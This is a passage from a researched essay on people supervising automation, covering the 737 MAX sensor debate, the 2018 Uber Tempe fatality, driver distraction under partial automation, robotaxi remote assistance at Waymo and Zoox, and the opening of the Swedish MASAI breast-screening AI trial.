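The accidents can be read more simply as the result of an ordinary engineering mistake that Boeing could correct. The FAA (2021) listed the use of a single angle-of-attack sensor as the first safety issue in its review of the aircraft. Jeffrey Guzzetti, a former head of the FAA's accident investigation division, took a similar view in the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019). He said the Indonesian investigators' report confirmed that Boeing had failed to ensure a safe design and that the FAA had failed to catch it. He added that both had already made sweeping changes to how they assessed the aircraft.

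The two angle-of-attack sensors differed by about 21 degrees on the Lion Air aircraft and by 59 on the Ethiopian one. Software that compared the readings and shut MCAS off when they disagreed would almost certainly have prevented both crashes. It would have needed only the second sensor's reading, not any broader understanding of the world.

Dekker and Woods reply that people treat each such accident as a separate fault with its own repair and so miss the general risk. A second sensor does have limits. If two sensors disagree, the software can detect that one is wrong but not which, so it can only switch itself off. The pilots then have to fly without it, and they need to know that it is off. Three sensors allow a majority vote, but ice or a design defect can affect several at once. The NTSB compares the MAX accidents with Air France flight 447, an Airbus that crashed in the Atlantic in 2009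 after ice blocked the probes that measure its airspeed. A succession of failure messages did not help that crew diagnose the problem quickly. Backup sensors make false readings rarer but may make the situation more confusing for the crew when one occurs.

A second sensor would also not have changed how Boeing assessed pilots. The NTSB was concerned that manufacturers had made the same assumptions about other aircraft, and recommended that the FAA have all the assumptions checked. This is the best reason to think the lesson applies to more than the sensor. The FAA's list of safety issues also covered more than the sensor. Its second issue was the repeated commands, which are part of what Dekker and Woods call strength.

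Soerjanto Tjahjono, who chaired the Indonesian investigating committee, said that avoiding any one of nine contributing factors might have prevented the Lion Air crash, according to Antara News' *Benang kusut penyebab jatuhnya Lion Air JT 610*. A better installation test or a fuller report from the previous crew could have kept the aircraft on the ground. A second sensor would also have prevented the crash, but that doesn't show that the sensor was the whole problem.

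Part of the disagreement is about what counts as "the automation". Dekker and Woods complain that engineers counted only the control software, which let people claim that it had not failed. Including the sensor, the alerts and the means of switching off describes more fairly what the pilots had to work with. But if poor training and a badly tested spare part also count, nearly any modern air accident becomes an automation failure, and the term explains little. *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (Chiou, 2024) discusses the limits of the concept as system boundaries expand.

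### Eighteen incidents and accidents

The two crashes involved the same software and the same kind of false reading, so they are closer to one case than two. In *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, Woods and Sarter (1998) had already suggested that many cockpit automation problems might be breakdowns in coordination between crews and machines rather than small, independent glitches.

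In a 2025 study, Mike Rayo and colleagues re-analysed eighteen aviation incidents and accidents using process tracing, which means following a case step by step. They focused on the automation, examining how mismatches arose in each case between the people, the machines and the actual situation, and how these were resolved. Woods (2025) summarises their method and results in *Risks Out-of-Control When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate*.

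Several of Rayo and colleagues' findings describe what happened on the MAX. Automated systems can counteract a crew's attempts to recover, too many alerts can hide the important one, and a misbehaving system can speed up events just when the crew needs time. Other findings apply to the second-sensor argument. Connections between automated systems can spread a failure that would otherwise stay isolated, or make backup systems fail together as though there were only one. Even automation meant to contain a failure can fail, and a false alert from it can lead the crew to do the wrong thing.

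This makes it much harder to treat the MAX as a freak event. But the findings mostly describe what automation can do, and eighteen cases cannot show how often that happens. Researchers who start from incidents and accidents also see few of the flights on which automation prevented trouble. According to its title, the study covers how automation helped as well as how it hindered, yet all six main findings in Woods's summary concern difficulties. The themes do give the crew a central part in resolving those difficulties by reconfiguring the automation.

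Studies of larger sets of cases have found broadly similar problems. In *Aircraft automation and human performance*, Hörhager (2025) examined 496 incidents from NASA's aviation safety reporting system. He notes that pilots mostly rate automation well and that accident rates have fallen, but that in critical situations automation can add to pilots' mental workload and reduce their awareness of the situation. Perez Gago (2025) studied final investigation reports from around the world for 2000 to 2024. She found that pilots had become better at responding to failures in relatively simple systems but still had difficulty with complex ones, particularly when the signs of failure were subtle or one system depended on another in an unexpected way.

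Automation may therefore have made flying safer overall while making some of the remaining failures harder to understand. Researchers cannot tell from either collection how many accidents automation prevented for each one it made worse. They would need to compare similar flights with and without a particular system, and airlines rarely fly the same aircraft in both configurations.

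## The person behind the wheel of a car that drives itself

Someone supervising a self-driving car may be alone and have only a few seconds to deal with a problem, whereas an airline crew has two trained pilots and usually several thousand feet of altitude in which to sort one out. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car was driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, when it struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. Rafaela Vasquez sat in the driver's seat. Her job was to watch the road and take over if the car made a mistake.

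### The last six seconds

The most detailed account of the crash is the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Uber had fitted a Volvo XC90 with its own driving system, which detected objects using cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light). The software classed each object as a vehicle, a bicycle, a pedestrian or "other", then predicted its path from its class and earlier positions. For example, it normally predicted that a vehicle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane.

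Whenever the software changed an object's class, it ignored the object's earlier positions and treated it as new. It also treated anything in the "other" class as stationary. The radar first detected Herzberg when the car was about 350 feet away and travelling at 44 mph.

| Seconds before impact | Software's class for Herzberg | Software's prediction | Operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path | Has just looked down |
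| 5.2 | Other | Stationary | Looking down |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | Looking down |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane | Looking down |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between moving along the next lane and stationary | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | Looking down |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Looking down |
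| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path | Looks up about 0.2 seconds later |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; an alert sounds | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | | | Turns the wheel |

The software detected an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to wait for one second whenever avoiding a collision would take very hard braking, because false alarms might make the car brake violently. The operator could take over during this delay, but the system did not alert her when the delay began. By the time it ended, even the hardest braking Uber allowed could not have prevented the collision. Uber had not designed the system to brake hard merely to soften an impact. The system instead sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown, and the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

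### What the software lacked

The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. The NTSB attributes this to her crossing away from a crosswalk, because Uber's design made no allowance for jaywalkers. Even the correct classification would not have been enough by itself, since the software could predict that a pedestrian would cross between intersections only from the pedestrian's observed movement, and only while the classification stayed the same.

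This was a parametrisation gap, and people at Uber already knew the missing fact, which was that pedestrians jaywalk. The company used motorised dummies to train operators to look out for jaywalkers, and operators told investigators that they routinely met real ones. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. The strip between the two carriageways had brick paving that looked like a path, so a person who saw it could guess that people sometimes crossed there, although signs directed pedestrians to the crosswalk.

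The software measured Herzberg's movement but stopped using her earlier positions each time it changed how it classified her. It then predicted her path as if she were an object standing still in the next lane, even though she was walking across the road. More accurate sensors would have fixed this only if they had also kept her classification from changing.

### What the operator was doing

A camera inside the car recorded where Vasquez was looking. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console. One glance lasted 26.5 seconds, on the stretch of road where the crash happened a lap later. In the three minutes before the crash, she looked down 23 times. Records show that her account was streaming a television show throughout the drive. The phone was outside the camera's view, but the NTSB concluded that she was looking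 at it.

Vasquez's last glance away from the road began just before the radar detected Herzberg and ended just after the software recognised the emergency. She was looking away for the five seconds in which the car relied on her to recognise a pedestrian. Uber had limited the car's hard braking because an operator was supposed to be watching, but Vasquez could look away for that long only because the car was driving itself.

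The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and respond. The road straightened 3.9 seconds before impact, with 243 feet left. The NTSB calculated that a driver who started braking fully within 1.9 seconds of that point would have stopped in time. It seems to have taken the 3.9 seconds and subtracted the roughly two seconds a full stop takes. But a car covers less ground while it brakes, so the 243 feet would have let the driver wait just over two and a half seconds before braking.

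However, someone supervising a car might use up much of that time, because she may reasonably wait to see whether the car responds to a pedestrian. A driver knows that the car will not brake unless she does. Uber also expected its operators to intervene only when a collision was imminent, not just because the software had misclassified something. An attentive operator would probably still have done better than Vasquez, but perhaps not as well as an attentive driver.

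This may not have been a vigilance problem. Mackworth's watchers were trying to see the signal and still missed it, whereas Vasquez had put her phone in the console before she left the garage. The NTSB called her distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency", but that label does not explain why it happened.

Uber's other operators provide better evidence. The company rarely checked its camera footage, yet between April 2017 and February 2018 it identified 18 operators who had broken its ban on phones, and it dismissed nine of them. Nobody can calculate a violation rate, because Uber kept no record of checks that found nothing. Still, operators risked their jobs to look at their phones, which suggests that the work gave them too little reason to keep watching. Uber required a break only after four and a half hours of driving, whereas the performance of Mackworth's watchers declined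 within half an hour.

The operators had also started working alone. Until autumn 2017, about five months before the crash, Uber put two people in each car. One watched the road, and the other used a laptop to monitor the car's path and note unusual events. Uber then replaced the laptop with a tablet on the dashboard and gave both jobs to one person, which let it run more cars. The NTSB found that this gave the remaining operator more to do and removed someone who could have spotted a hazard or reminded her of her duties. The reminders may have mattered more than the help spotting hazards, since the second person often had a laptop to look at. People are less likely to watch television at work when a colleague is beside them, and Fraser's volunteers had kept up their performance better when he stayed in the room.

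### Blame

The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment, its weak oversight of operators and its lack of measures against inattention, and traced all three to an inadequate safety culture. It listed Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs as other contributing factors.

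Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide and declined to charge Uber. According to NPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*, she pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. Her lawyers said she had been reading work messages on a company phone while the television show played on her own phone, and that Uber should share the blame for leaving her alone in the car. The prosecutor replied that she "had one job and one job only", to keep her eyes on the road. But Uber had given her a second job when it removed her colleague, and she occasionally had to look away from the road to use the tablet.

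### Do ordinary drivers do the same?

Many cars on sale have partial automation, which steers and controls speed while the driver must still watch the road. SAE International, an engineering standards body, calls this Level 2 on a scale from 0 to 5. Uber was aiming for Level 4, where a car needs no supervisor under set conditions, but its test operators did much the same job as the driver of a Level 2 car.

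Partial automation still relies on the driver to pay attention and watch the road, even though carmakers and regulators often present automation as a cure for human error. *How to keep drivers engaged while supervising driving automation?* (Cabrall, Eriksson and colleagues, 2019) cites a study in which the US car safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), examined 5,471 crashes and assigned the critical reason to the driver in 93% of them. These reasons included inattention and failing to look properly.

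Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, lent cars to 20 volunteers and recorded what they did (Reagan, Teoh and colleagues, 2021, *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial*). Some had adaptive cruise control, which keeps a safe distance from the car in front. Others had a Volvo with Pilot Assist, which also keeps the car centred in its lane. The researchers counted drivers as disengaged when they used a phone, operated the car's electronics or took their hands off the wheel.

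According to IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*, drivers were more than twice as likely to be disengaged after a month with Pilot Assist as at the start. They were also more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when driving manually. The 12-fold increase is less alarming than it sounds, because almost nobody takes both hands off the wheel for long in a car that doesn't steer itself. The doubling is better evidence because it compares people using the same system before and after they got used to it.

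*Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2025), a later analysis, compared three groups that had driven the Volvo for four weeks. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* reports that drivers were much more likely to check their phones, eat or do something similar with Pilot Assist than without it. Some became more distracted as the weeks passed, but the third group was distracted more than 30% of the time in both halves of the month, with little change between them. Growing trust therefore cannot fully explain the distraction, because some drivers were often distracted almost as soon as the car took over the steering.

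Drivers also choose when to turn the system on. Someone who wants to answer a message may turn the system on first, but might have answered even without it. In that case the automation has reduced an existing risk. The trials measured distraction, not crashes, so they support the claim that the driver's weakness changes form but cannot show whether the new form is more harmful than the old one.

### Crashes and investigations

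Crash investigations show that the harm can be serious. In its Tempe report, the NTSB cites two earlier crashes of partly automated cars, in Florida in 2016 and California in 2018. It found that the drivers' inattention and overreliance on automation were among the probable causes of both. In the Florida crash, a Tesla running on Autopilot hit a semitrailer, and the Tesla's driver died.

NHTSA's most serious current investigation concerns a more capable Tesla system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, which also requires the driver's constant attention. Associated Press' *Tesla faces wider probe of self-driving feature* (2026) reports that the agency is examining nine crashes in fog, glare and similar conditions. The cameras did not detect hazards, and the software did not quickly alert drivers to take over. Tesla told the agency that newer software would have prevented three of the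 nine crashes.

In March 2026 NHTSA moved the case to an engineering analysis, which could lead to a recall of 3.2 million vehicles. Land Line's *Tesla 'self-driving' feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* says this step means the agency has found enough to suggest a real and significant safety problem. The agency has not yet found the system defective.

In these crashes, as in the one in Tempe, a driver who relies on the car to alert her to problems will get no useful warning if the software cannot detect that its cameras have missed something. She has to notice the fog and also realise that the cameras may pick up less than she can see.

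Later reports describe more deaths but do little to explain them. *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) describes a crash that killed a man, and *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) describes three others. The records for all four list driver assistance as engaged but are partly redacted. The fact that a system was on does not show that it caused the crash. To tell a software failure from an inattentive driver, outside researchers would need to know what the car did, what warnings it gave and where the driver was looking.

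### How a car checks that someone is watching

A car cannot measure attention directly, so driver monitoring relies on signs of it. The most common method in 2017 was to check the steering with a sensor that measures torque, the turning force on the wheel. A hand holding the wheel normally applies a little torque, but the driver may be looking at a phone in the other hand. A camera aimed at the driver's face can estimate where she is looking. Of the seven manufacturers whose systems Cabrall and colleagues compared, only General Motors used such a camera, and Infiniti's system appeared not to react to inattentive drivers at all.

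Most systems begin with a mild warning and make it stronger if the driver does not respond. Tesla's had the most steps. From videos that owners had posted online, Cabrall and colleagues worked out roughly what happened after the first message to hold the wheel:

- After 2 seconds, the border of the instrument display began to flash.
- After 15 seconds the car beeped twice, and after 25 seconds it beeped four times.
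- After 30 seconds it beeped continuously, began to slow down and withdrew automatic steering for the rest of the drive.
- After 37 seconds it turned on its hazard lights.

IIHS tested how people respond to escalating reminders by giving a 2020 Tesla Model 3 to 14 drivers who had never used partial automation. They drove it for a month, covering more than 12,000 miles in total, according to Electronics360. Autopilot relied on a torque sensor at the time, as Quartz notes. The drivers learned to respond to reminders faster, so fewer warnings escalated in the second half of the study.

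IIHS found that many drivers had learned the timing of the reminders, which let them do other things in between. A carmaker that counted only escalated warnings would wrongly conclude that its drivers had become more attentive. IIHS's president, David Harkey, said that people who learn that paying attention means nudging the wheel will do that. The reminders clearly changed behaviour, but since all 14 drivers had them, the study cannot show whether people would have watched the road even less without them.

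A gaze camera comes closer to measuring attention. After the Tempe crash, Uber installed one that sounded a chime when the operator looked away for several seconds and sent a report to a supervisor. If a chime set to three seconds had been in the car on the night of the crash, it would have sounded about three seconds before impact, leaving Vasquez between one and two seconds to look up, understand what she saw and brake hard enough to stop. That might not have been enough time. But the chime would also have sounded several times in the previous three minutes, and reports from earlier shifts might have led Uber to act long before the crash.

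Even a perfect gaze camera cannot detect whether a driver is thinking about the road. The men who watched automation steer a drone reported frequent mind wandering, and many may have been looking at the screen at the time. A camera is useful mainly against phones and other distractions that draw the driver's eyes off the road.

### Other ways to keep a supervisor attentive

Cabrall and colleagues surveyed influential research on supervising automation, in driving and other fields, and sorted its recommendations into six approaches. Most studies recommended more than one.

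| Approach | Share of studies that addressed it |
|---|---|
| Avoid having a person supervise automation at all | Under about 5% |
| Automate for less of the time, or in fewer conditions | About 50% |
| Change how the role feels, for example by sharing responsibility | Under about 20% |
| Train, select or reward people | About 50% |
| Design displays and tasks to support the person's understanding | About 70% or more |
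| Use information from the task and the surroundings | About 70% or more |

The percentages show what researchers recommend, not how well it works. Few suggested the first approach, perhaps because people who study how to supervise automation are unlikely to conclude that nobody should do it. The survey is useful because it shows how narrow the carmakers' methods were. Their instructions, warnings and indirect measures of attention are all meant to correct a driver who has stopped watching, whereas most of the six approaches would change the job to give her more reason to watch.

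Uber combined several safeguards when it resumed testing in December 2018. It put a second person back in the car, limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift with a break after two, and tested only on a one-mile loop at up to 25 mph. It also changed the software to allow for jaywalkers and to keep an object's earlier positions when reclassifying it. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. That is encouraging, but Uber's engineers already knew which crash the software had to avoid.

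### Sharing control or handing it over

Changing the driver's job means deciding who should steer. Under traded control, the person and the machine take turns driving. In Uber's test car, for example, the system switched off as soon as the operator steered, braked or accelerated. Under shared control, both act at once. A motor can push the steering wheel gently towards the computer's chosen path, for instance, while the driver keeps steering and can feel and resist the push.

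Supporters of shared control can argue that it keeps the driver practised and aware of the road. She also feels at once when the computer steers somewhere she doesn't want to go, and she never has to take over after doing none of the driving. But she gets little rest, which is much of what buyers want from automation. If the computer is wrong she has to work against it, as the Lion Air captain did, and if it is usually right she may let it steer while her hands rest on the wheel. Traded control makes it clear who is driving and can give the person a real break, but it depends on a safe handover.

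Whether handing over or sharing control is better depends largely on how early the system can detect that it needs help. Uber's system alerted the operator in advance when the car was about to leave the mapped area. About 19 minutes before the crash, Vasquez took control within three seconds of an alert that the system was disengaging. Handing over can work well in such cases, but it cannot work when the software doesn't recognise the problem until a second before impact. Shared control has an advantage then because the driver is already steering.

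The roles can also be reversed, with the person driving and the machine watching for mistakes, as Fitts and his colleagues suggested in 1951. The Volvo in Tempe came with such a system, which could brake automatically for pedestrians. Uber had set it to switch off whenever Uber's software was driving, partly because the two systems' radars might interfere with each other. When Volvo simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg walked, the car avoided her in 17 and slowed to under 10 mph in the other three. These simulations assumed perfect sensors, but Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, staged the crash on a closed course with a dummy. An ordinary XC90 either avoided the dummy or slowed down considerably, so the system would probably have helped in Tempe, without anyone having to watch it.

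Automatic braking leaves all the driving to the person, so it does not offer what the makers of self-driving cars are trying to sell. Tesla has begun to remove the driver. According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), on 3 September 2026 the company put a small number of Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel or pedals, into commercial service in Austin, Texas. The same day, NHTSA opened an inquiry into how Tesla had certified that the cars met federal safety standards. A Cybercab has no driver who can stop watching the road, but it also has no driver to supply a fact that the software lacks.

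## Remote staff who answer a robotaxi's questions

Companies that run driverless taxis keep staff in offices, sometimes on another continent, to supply facts that the cars' software lacks. They call this remote assistance. A helper waits for a car to send a request, answers it and moves on to a request from another car. Uber's test operators, by contrast, had to watch the road for hours in case the software made a mistake.

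### How a request works

Waymo, the leading American robotaxi company, describes its system in *Fleet response* (2024). When the software finds a situation ambiguous, it sends a request to an agent. She sees live video from the car's outside cameras and a three-dimensional picture of what the car has detected, and she can rewind the video to see what just happened. Usually she answers a specific question, such as which lane a strange arrangement of traffic cones is meant to close. In harder cases she can tell the car to use a particular lane or propose a path for it.

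The software keeps control of the car throughout. It keeps analysing the scene while it waits for an answer, and Waymo says it resolves the vast majority of requests before an agent replies. It also checks the agent's advice against what its sensors detect. In one Waymo video, an agent proposes a path and the car delays taking it because a cyclist is about to enter it. Agents cannot steer or brake, though one tool lets specially trained staff prompt a stopped car to move onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 mph. Waymo said in February 2026 that it had never used this tool outside training.

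Zoox, another robotaxi company, has a similar system. NextDraft's *Me and My RC* quotes a New York Times description of a Zoox car coming across unfamiliar roadworks. A short message appears at the side of a technician's screen, and she draws a new route around the roadworks with her mouse. The car's software then decides whether and how to follow it. But Zoox's staff will also monitor the operation to keep passengers and vehicles safe, according to an NHTSA letter about the company's permission to operate.

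Remote staff do different jobs at other companies. Tesla's staff can drive a car remotely at up to 10 mph as a last resort. At Motional, the car stops and sends a proposed plan, which the agent can approve or replace. This resembles the automatic version of the flight planner, whose finished routes gave pilots less reason to think about the weather. Motional's agents may have the same trouble noticing what a plan leaves out. They also have live video of the road, but the flight planner study cannot show how much that helps.

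### What the companies have disclosed

These details about Tesla and Motional come from letters that seven companies sent to Senator Edward Markey (2026), who had asked how they use remote staff. Waymo told him that it had about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any time, for a fleet of more than 3,000 cars. About half of the agents were in Arizona and Michigan, and the rest were in the Philippines. In the same letter, Waymo lists the ratio of operators to vehicles as confidential, but its figures work out to about one agent for every 43 cars. That ratio is rough because not every car is on the road at once and some agents can't handle every kind of request.

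*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, says that all seven companies refused to disclose how often their staff help. Waymo argued that the number of requests reveals little about its software, because the software withdraws so many of them. That objection is reasonable, but Waymo could have published the number of answers its agents give. Motional said that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% by 2026. This shows that the mix of requests has changed, but it doesn't show that there are fewer of them.

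### How many helpers a fleet needs

A simple formula gives the average number of helpers who are busy at any moment:

busy helpers = cars × requests per car per hour × seconds per request ÷ 3,600

As an invented example, suppose 1,000 cars each send one request an hour, and each request takes a helper 30 seconds. Then about 8 helpers are busy on average. If every car sends 30 requests an hour, the company needs at least 250 helpers.

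The company needs a few more helpers than the average, because requests sometimes coincide. If requests arrive independently, more than 14 will be in progress at once only about 2% of the time, so 14 helpers could answer nearly all of them immediately. But those 14 can answer only 1,680 requests an hour. If an event makes every car need an answer every two minutes, each car will get an answer about every 36 minutes and spend most of the time in between standing still.

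Even with the formula, Waymo's figures are too limited to work out how often agents answer its cars' questions. If all 70 agents were always busy and each request took 30 seconds, they would give 8,400 answers an hour. Waymo's cars together drive about 4 million miles a week, or about 24,000 miles each hour on average, which would mean one answer every three miles. The true rate is presumably much lower, since agents who were always busy would keep cars waiting. The staffing figures alone are consistent with one answer every ten miles or one every thousand.

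### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, and traffic lights across much of the city went dark. Fortune (2025) reports that some Waymo cars stopped in front of intersections with their hazard lights blinking, and others stopped in the middle of them.

Waymo's cars are programmed to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes a car also requested confirmation from a remote agent before crossing, and waited until it got an answer. Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services, that this worked without notable problems for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose well above normal and answers slowed, leaving some cars stopped at intersections. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

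Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that met the commission's definition of a car unable to proceed without outside help. More than 96% of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo says some of the stops had other causes, such as congestion, and that it cannot always tell whether a car needed help.

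SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, confused the number of stops with the number of cars when it wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but the harm it described was serious. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. One Waymo delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and others got in the way of firefighters going to two fires, including the one at the substation. City staff also struggled to reach the company. According to The Voice of San Francisco, an emergency official told a hearing that staff called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and that one staff member spent 53 minutes on hold.

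Most crossings went well. Waymo reports in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. So the software usually had the right rule for a dark signal, and the confirmation step turned a manageable problem into a traffic jam. Waymo had added the step as a precaution when its service was new and kept it because it had worked in smaller power cuts.

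A fleet of 829 ordinary taxis would have had 829 drivers to look at the traffic lights. Remote assistance saves labour because companies assume that only a few cars will need a person at any one time. That assumption fails in a power cut, which affects every car in the area at once. Hiring enough staff for the worst hour of the year would remove much of the saving. But Missy Cummings, a robotics researcher and former adviser to the federal road safety regulator, told Insurance Journal (2025) that the government should require companies to have backup remote staff for catastrophic failures.

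Waymo's main remedy was to reduce the number of questions. The cars had been requesting much the same information at each intersection, when a person could have supplied it once for the whole district. Waymo can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives that information to every car there. It also has an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. These measures should work well in the next power cut, but an earthquake or a flood might produce thousands of questions that no one has prepared a marker for.

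Zoox says it monitors how busy its staff are and, if necessary, will take robotaxis out of service, call in more people or transfer requests to another centre. Reducing the fleet helps if the company acts early, but each car that is already stuck still needs an answer, and the order may matter. According to a commentary from Stanford CIS, a research centre on law and technology, some of the stalled robotaxis were blocking others. Helpers who deal with each car separately may clear one to drive while another is still in its way.

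### The Austin school bus

A helper can also give a prompt but wrong answer. NTSB's preliminary report *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an incident in Austin, Texas, on the morning of 12 January 2026. A school bus had stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms extended. Texas law requires drivers to stop for such a bus, including oncoming drivers on an undivided road.

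An empty, oncoming Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus that had its stop arms out. Three cars then passed the bus in the next lane. The Waymo sent remote assistance a question: "is this a school bus with active signals?" After another car passed, an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. The car behind it followed, and nobody was hurt.

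In Austin the software detected the parametrisation gap, since it stopped and requested the fact that mattered. Entering it was easy, because the agent only had to choose an answer, but she got the fact wrong. The NTSB has not yet said why.

The question's wording may have contributed. It combines two facts, whether the vehicle is a school bus and whether its signals are on, so a "No" could mean that either is false. The other traffic could also have misled the agent. Four cars had passed the bus before she answered, and someone who had just opened the video might have taken that to mean passing was allowed. Both explanations are guesses until investigators report what she saw.

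Markey's office also suggested that the agent might not have had an American driving licence, or that a slow connection might have shown her an outdated picture. Neither explanation seems likely. The agents without American licences work abroad, and this one was in Michigan. Waymo says the typical one-way delay from its American centres is 150 milliseconds, and the bus still had its stop arms out when the car passed.

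The office had a stronger case when it questioned the companies' assurance that their cars reject dangerous advice. A car can reject a path when its own sensors show a cyclist in the way. But it has little basis for rejecting a wrong answer about a rule or a signal, because it sends the question when it can't determine the answer itself. The lane beside the school bus was clear, but the law requires drivers to wait anyway because a child might run out.

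Waymo could make the car more cautious in such cases, for example by keeping it stopped until two agents agree. That would add little delay around school buses, which rarely stop for long. Requiring two agents for every kind of question would double the work and make a backlog like the one in San Francisco more likely.

### Understanding a scene in seconds

A driver who meets a school bus has been following the street for some time, but a remote agent may have been looking at a different city half a minute earlier. The plant operators Bainbridge described came in early to get a feel for the process. Waymo says its agents answer requests in "a matter of seconds" on average, including the transmission delay, but this figure does not measure how quickly they understand what they see. Waymo assesses its agents on both correctness and handling time, which can conflict when a scene is confusing.

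*Human-Centered Design and Evaluation of a Workplace for the Remote Assistance* (2023) follows the psychologist Mica Endsley in dividing situation awareness into three steps. The operator has to perceive the relevant things, such as signs and pedestrians, then understand what they mean for the car, and then predict what will happen next. Each step depends on the one before, and remote operators are at a disadvantage from the first because they see only what the sensors capture and the screen displays. The study cites an experiment by Darken and colleagues in which people watching a video feed were poor at identifying objects and keeping track of where they were.

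*Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators* (Mutzenich, Durant and colleagues, 2021) argues that a remote operator's awareness differs so much from a driver's that the standard classifications of automated driving should include the role, so that regulators can set requirements for training and equipment. For *Situation Awareness in Remote Operators of Autonomous Vehicles* (2021), the same team showed ten people eight videos of driving on different kinds of road. When each video stopped, the participants described what was happening and what might happen next. This method shows what people notice without questions to prompt them, which is useful for designing a display.

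It did not test speed, however, and its viewers had watched each scene develop before they had to describe it. A Waymo agent has a narrower task, since a question about cones or signals directs her to the relevant part of the scene. This should make her faster but may also make her less likely to notice something the question leaves out. To find out how long she needs, researchers could show agents recorded requests, cut off the video after 2, 5 or 10 seconds, and compare their answers with what the scene contained. Waymo already trains agents on recorded events, so it probably has the recordings needed.

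### When the car sends no request

Remote assistance removes much of the vigilance problem, because the request signals when the helper needs to pay attention. But the request is an alarm, and Bainbridge objected that someone has to notice when an alarm fails. If the software makes a mistake with high confidence, it sends no request, and Waymo's agents have no way to find out because they do not continuously monitor the cars.

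A car's request for help may also come too late. Uber's software in Tempe detected the emergency too late for remote staff to help. Waymo says its cars have to avoid collisions on their own and that requests to remote staff are not meant for that purpose.

The other school bus incidents may include failures of this kind. Texas officials said Waymo's cars had illegally passed stopped school buses at least 19 times between the start of the school year and December 2025, according to The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026). Waymo then recalled 3,067 cars for a software update. The January incident happened after the recall, and Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reports one more on 25 March. Investigators would need Waymo's logs to tell whether a car never sent a question or received a wrong answer,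 because both look the same from the street. The remedies differ, since better-trained agents cannot help a car that doesn't contact them.

A company can adjust how uncertain the software must be before it requests help, much as a watcher on Mackworth's clock could be more or less ready to press the key. A low threshold catches more of the cases where the car needs help, but it also produces more unnecessary requests, which keep helpers busy and can leave cars waiting. Waymo has tended to set it low, saying that its cars may request help even when they can confidently proceed. After the power cut, it reduced the requests about dark signals. That was sensible when Waymo could send the cars information about the power cut directly, but a company that only raised the threshold would get fewer delays and more mistakes made without a request for help.

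Companies have a financial incentive to reduce how often their robotaxis ask remote staff for help. In *All Robotaxis Have Remote Drivers*, Koopman expects people to remain part of robotaxi operations into the next decade. He argues that a company may become profitable if it reduces human involvement enough, but may go out of business after a high-profile crash if it reduces that involvement too far or in the wrong way.

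Waymo reports that over its first 127 million driverless miles, its cars had 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse than human drivers had in the same areas. This is the company's own comparison, and it covers the whole system, so it doesn't measure how much the remote staff contribute or how often they make mistakes. It also leaves out harms other than crashes, such as delaying an ambulance.

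## Doctors who read scans and examinations with AI

Medicine can provide better evidence than Waymo's crash figures because researchers can randomly assign patients to doctors who work with or without AI. A large Swedish trial of breast screening did this, and it gives unusually strong evidence that a person and a machine together can do better than people alone.

### The MASAI trial

In standard Swedish breast screening, two radiologists read each woman's mammogram, an X-ray of the breasts. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to either this double reading or AI-supported reading. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for risk. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, one radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software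 also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists, according to Lund University.

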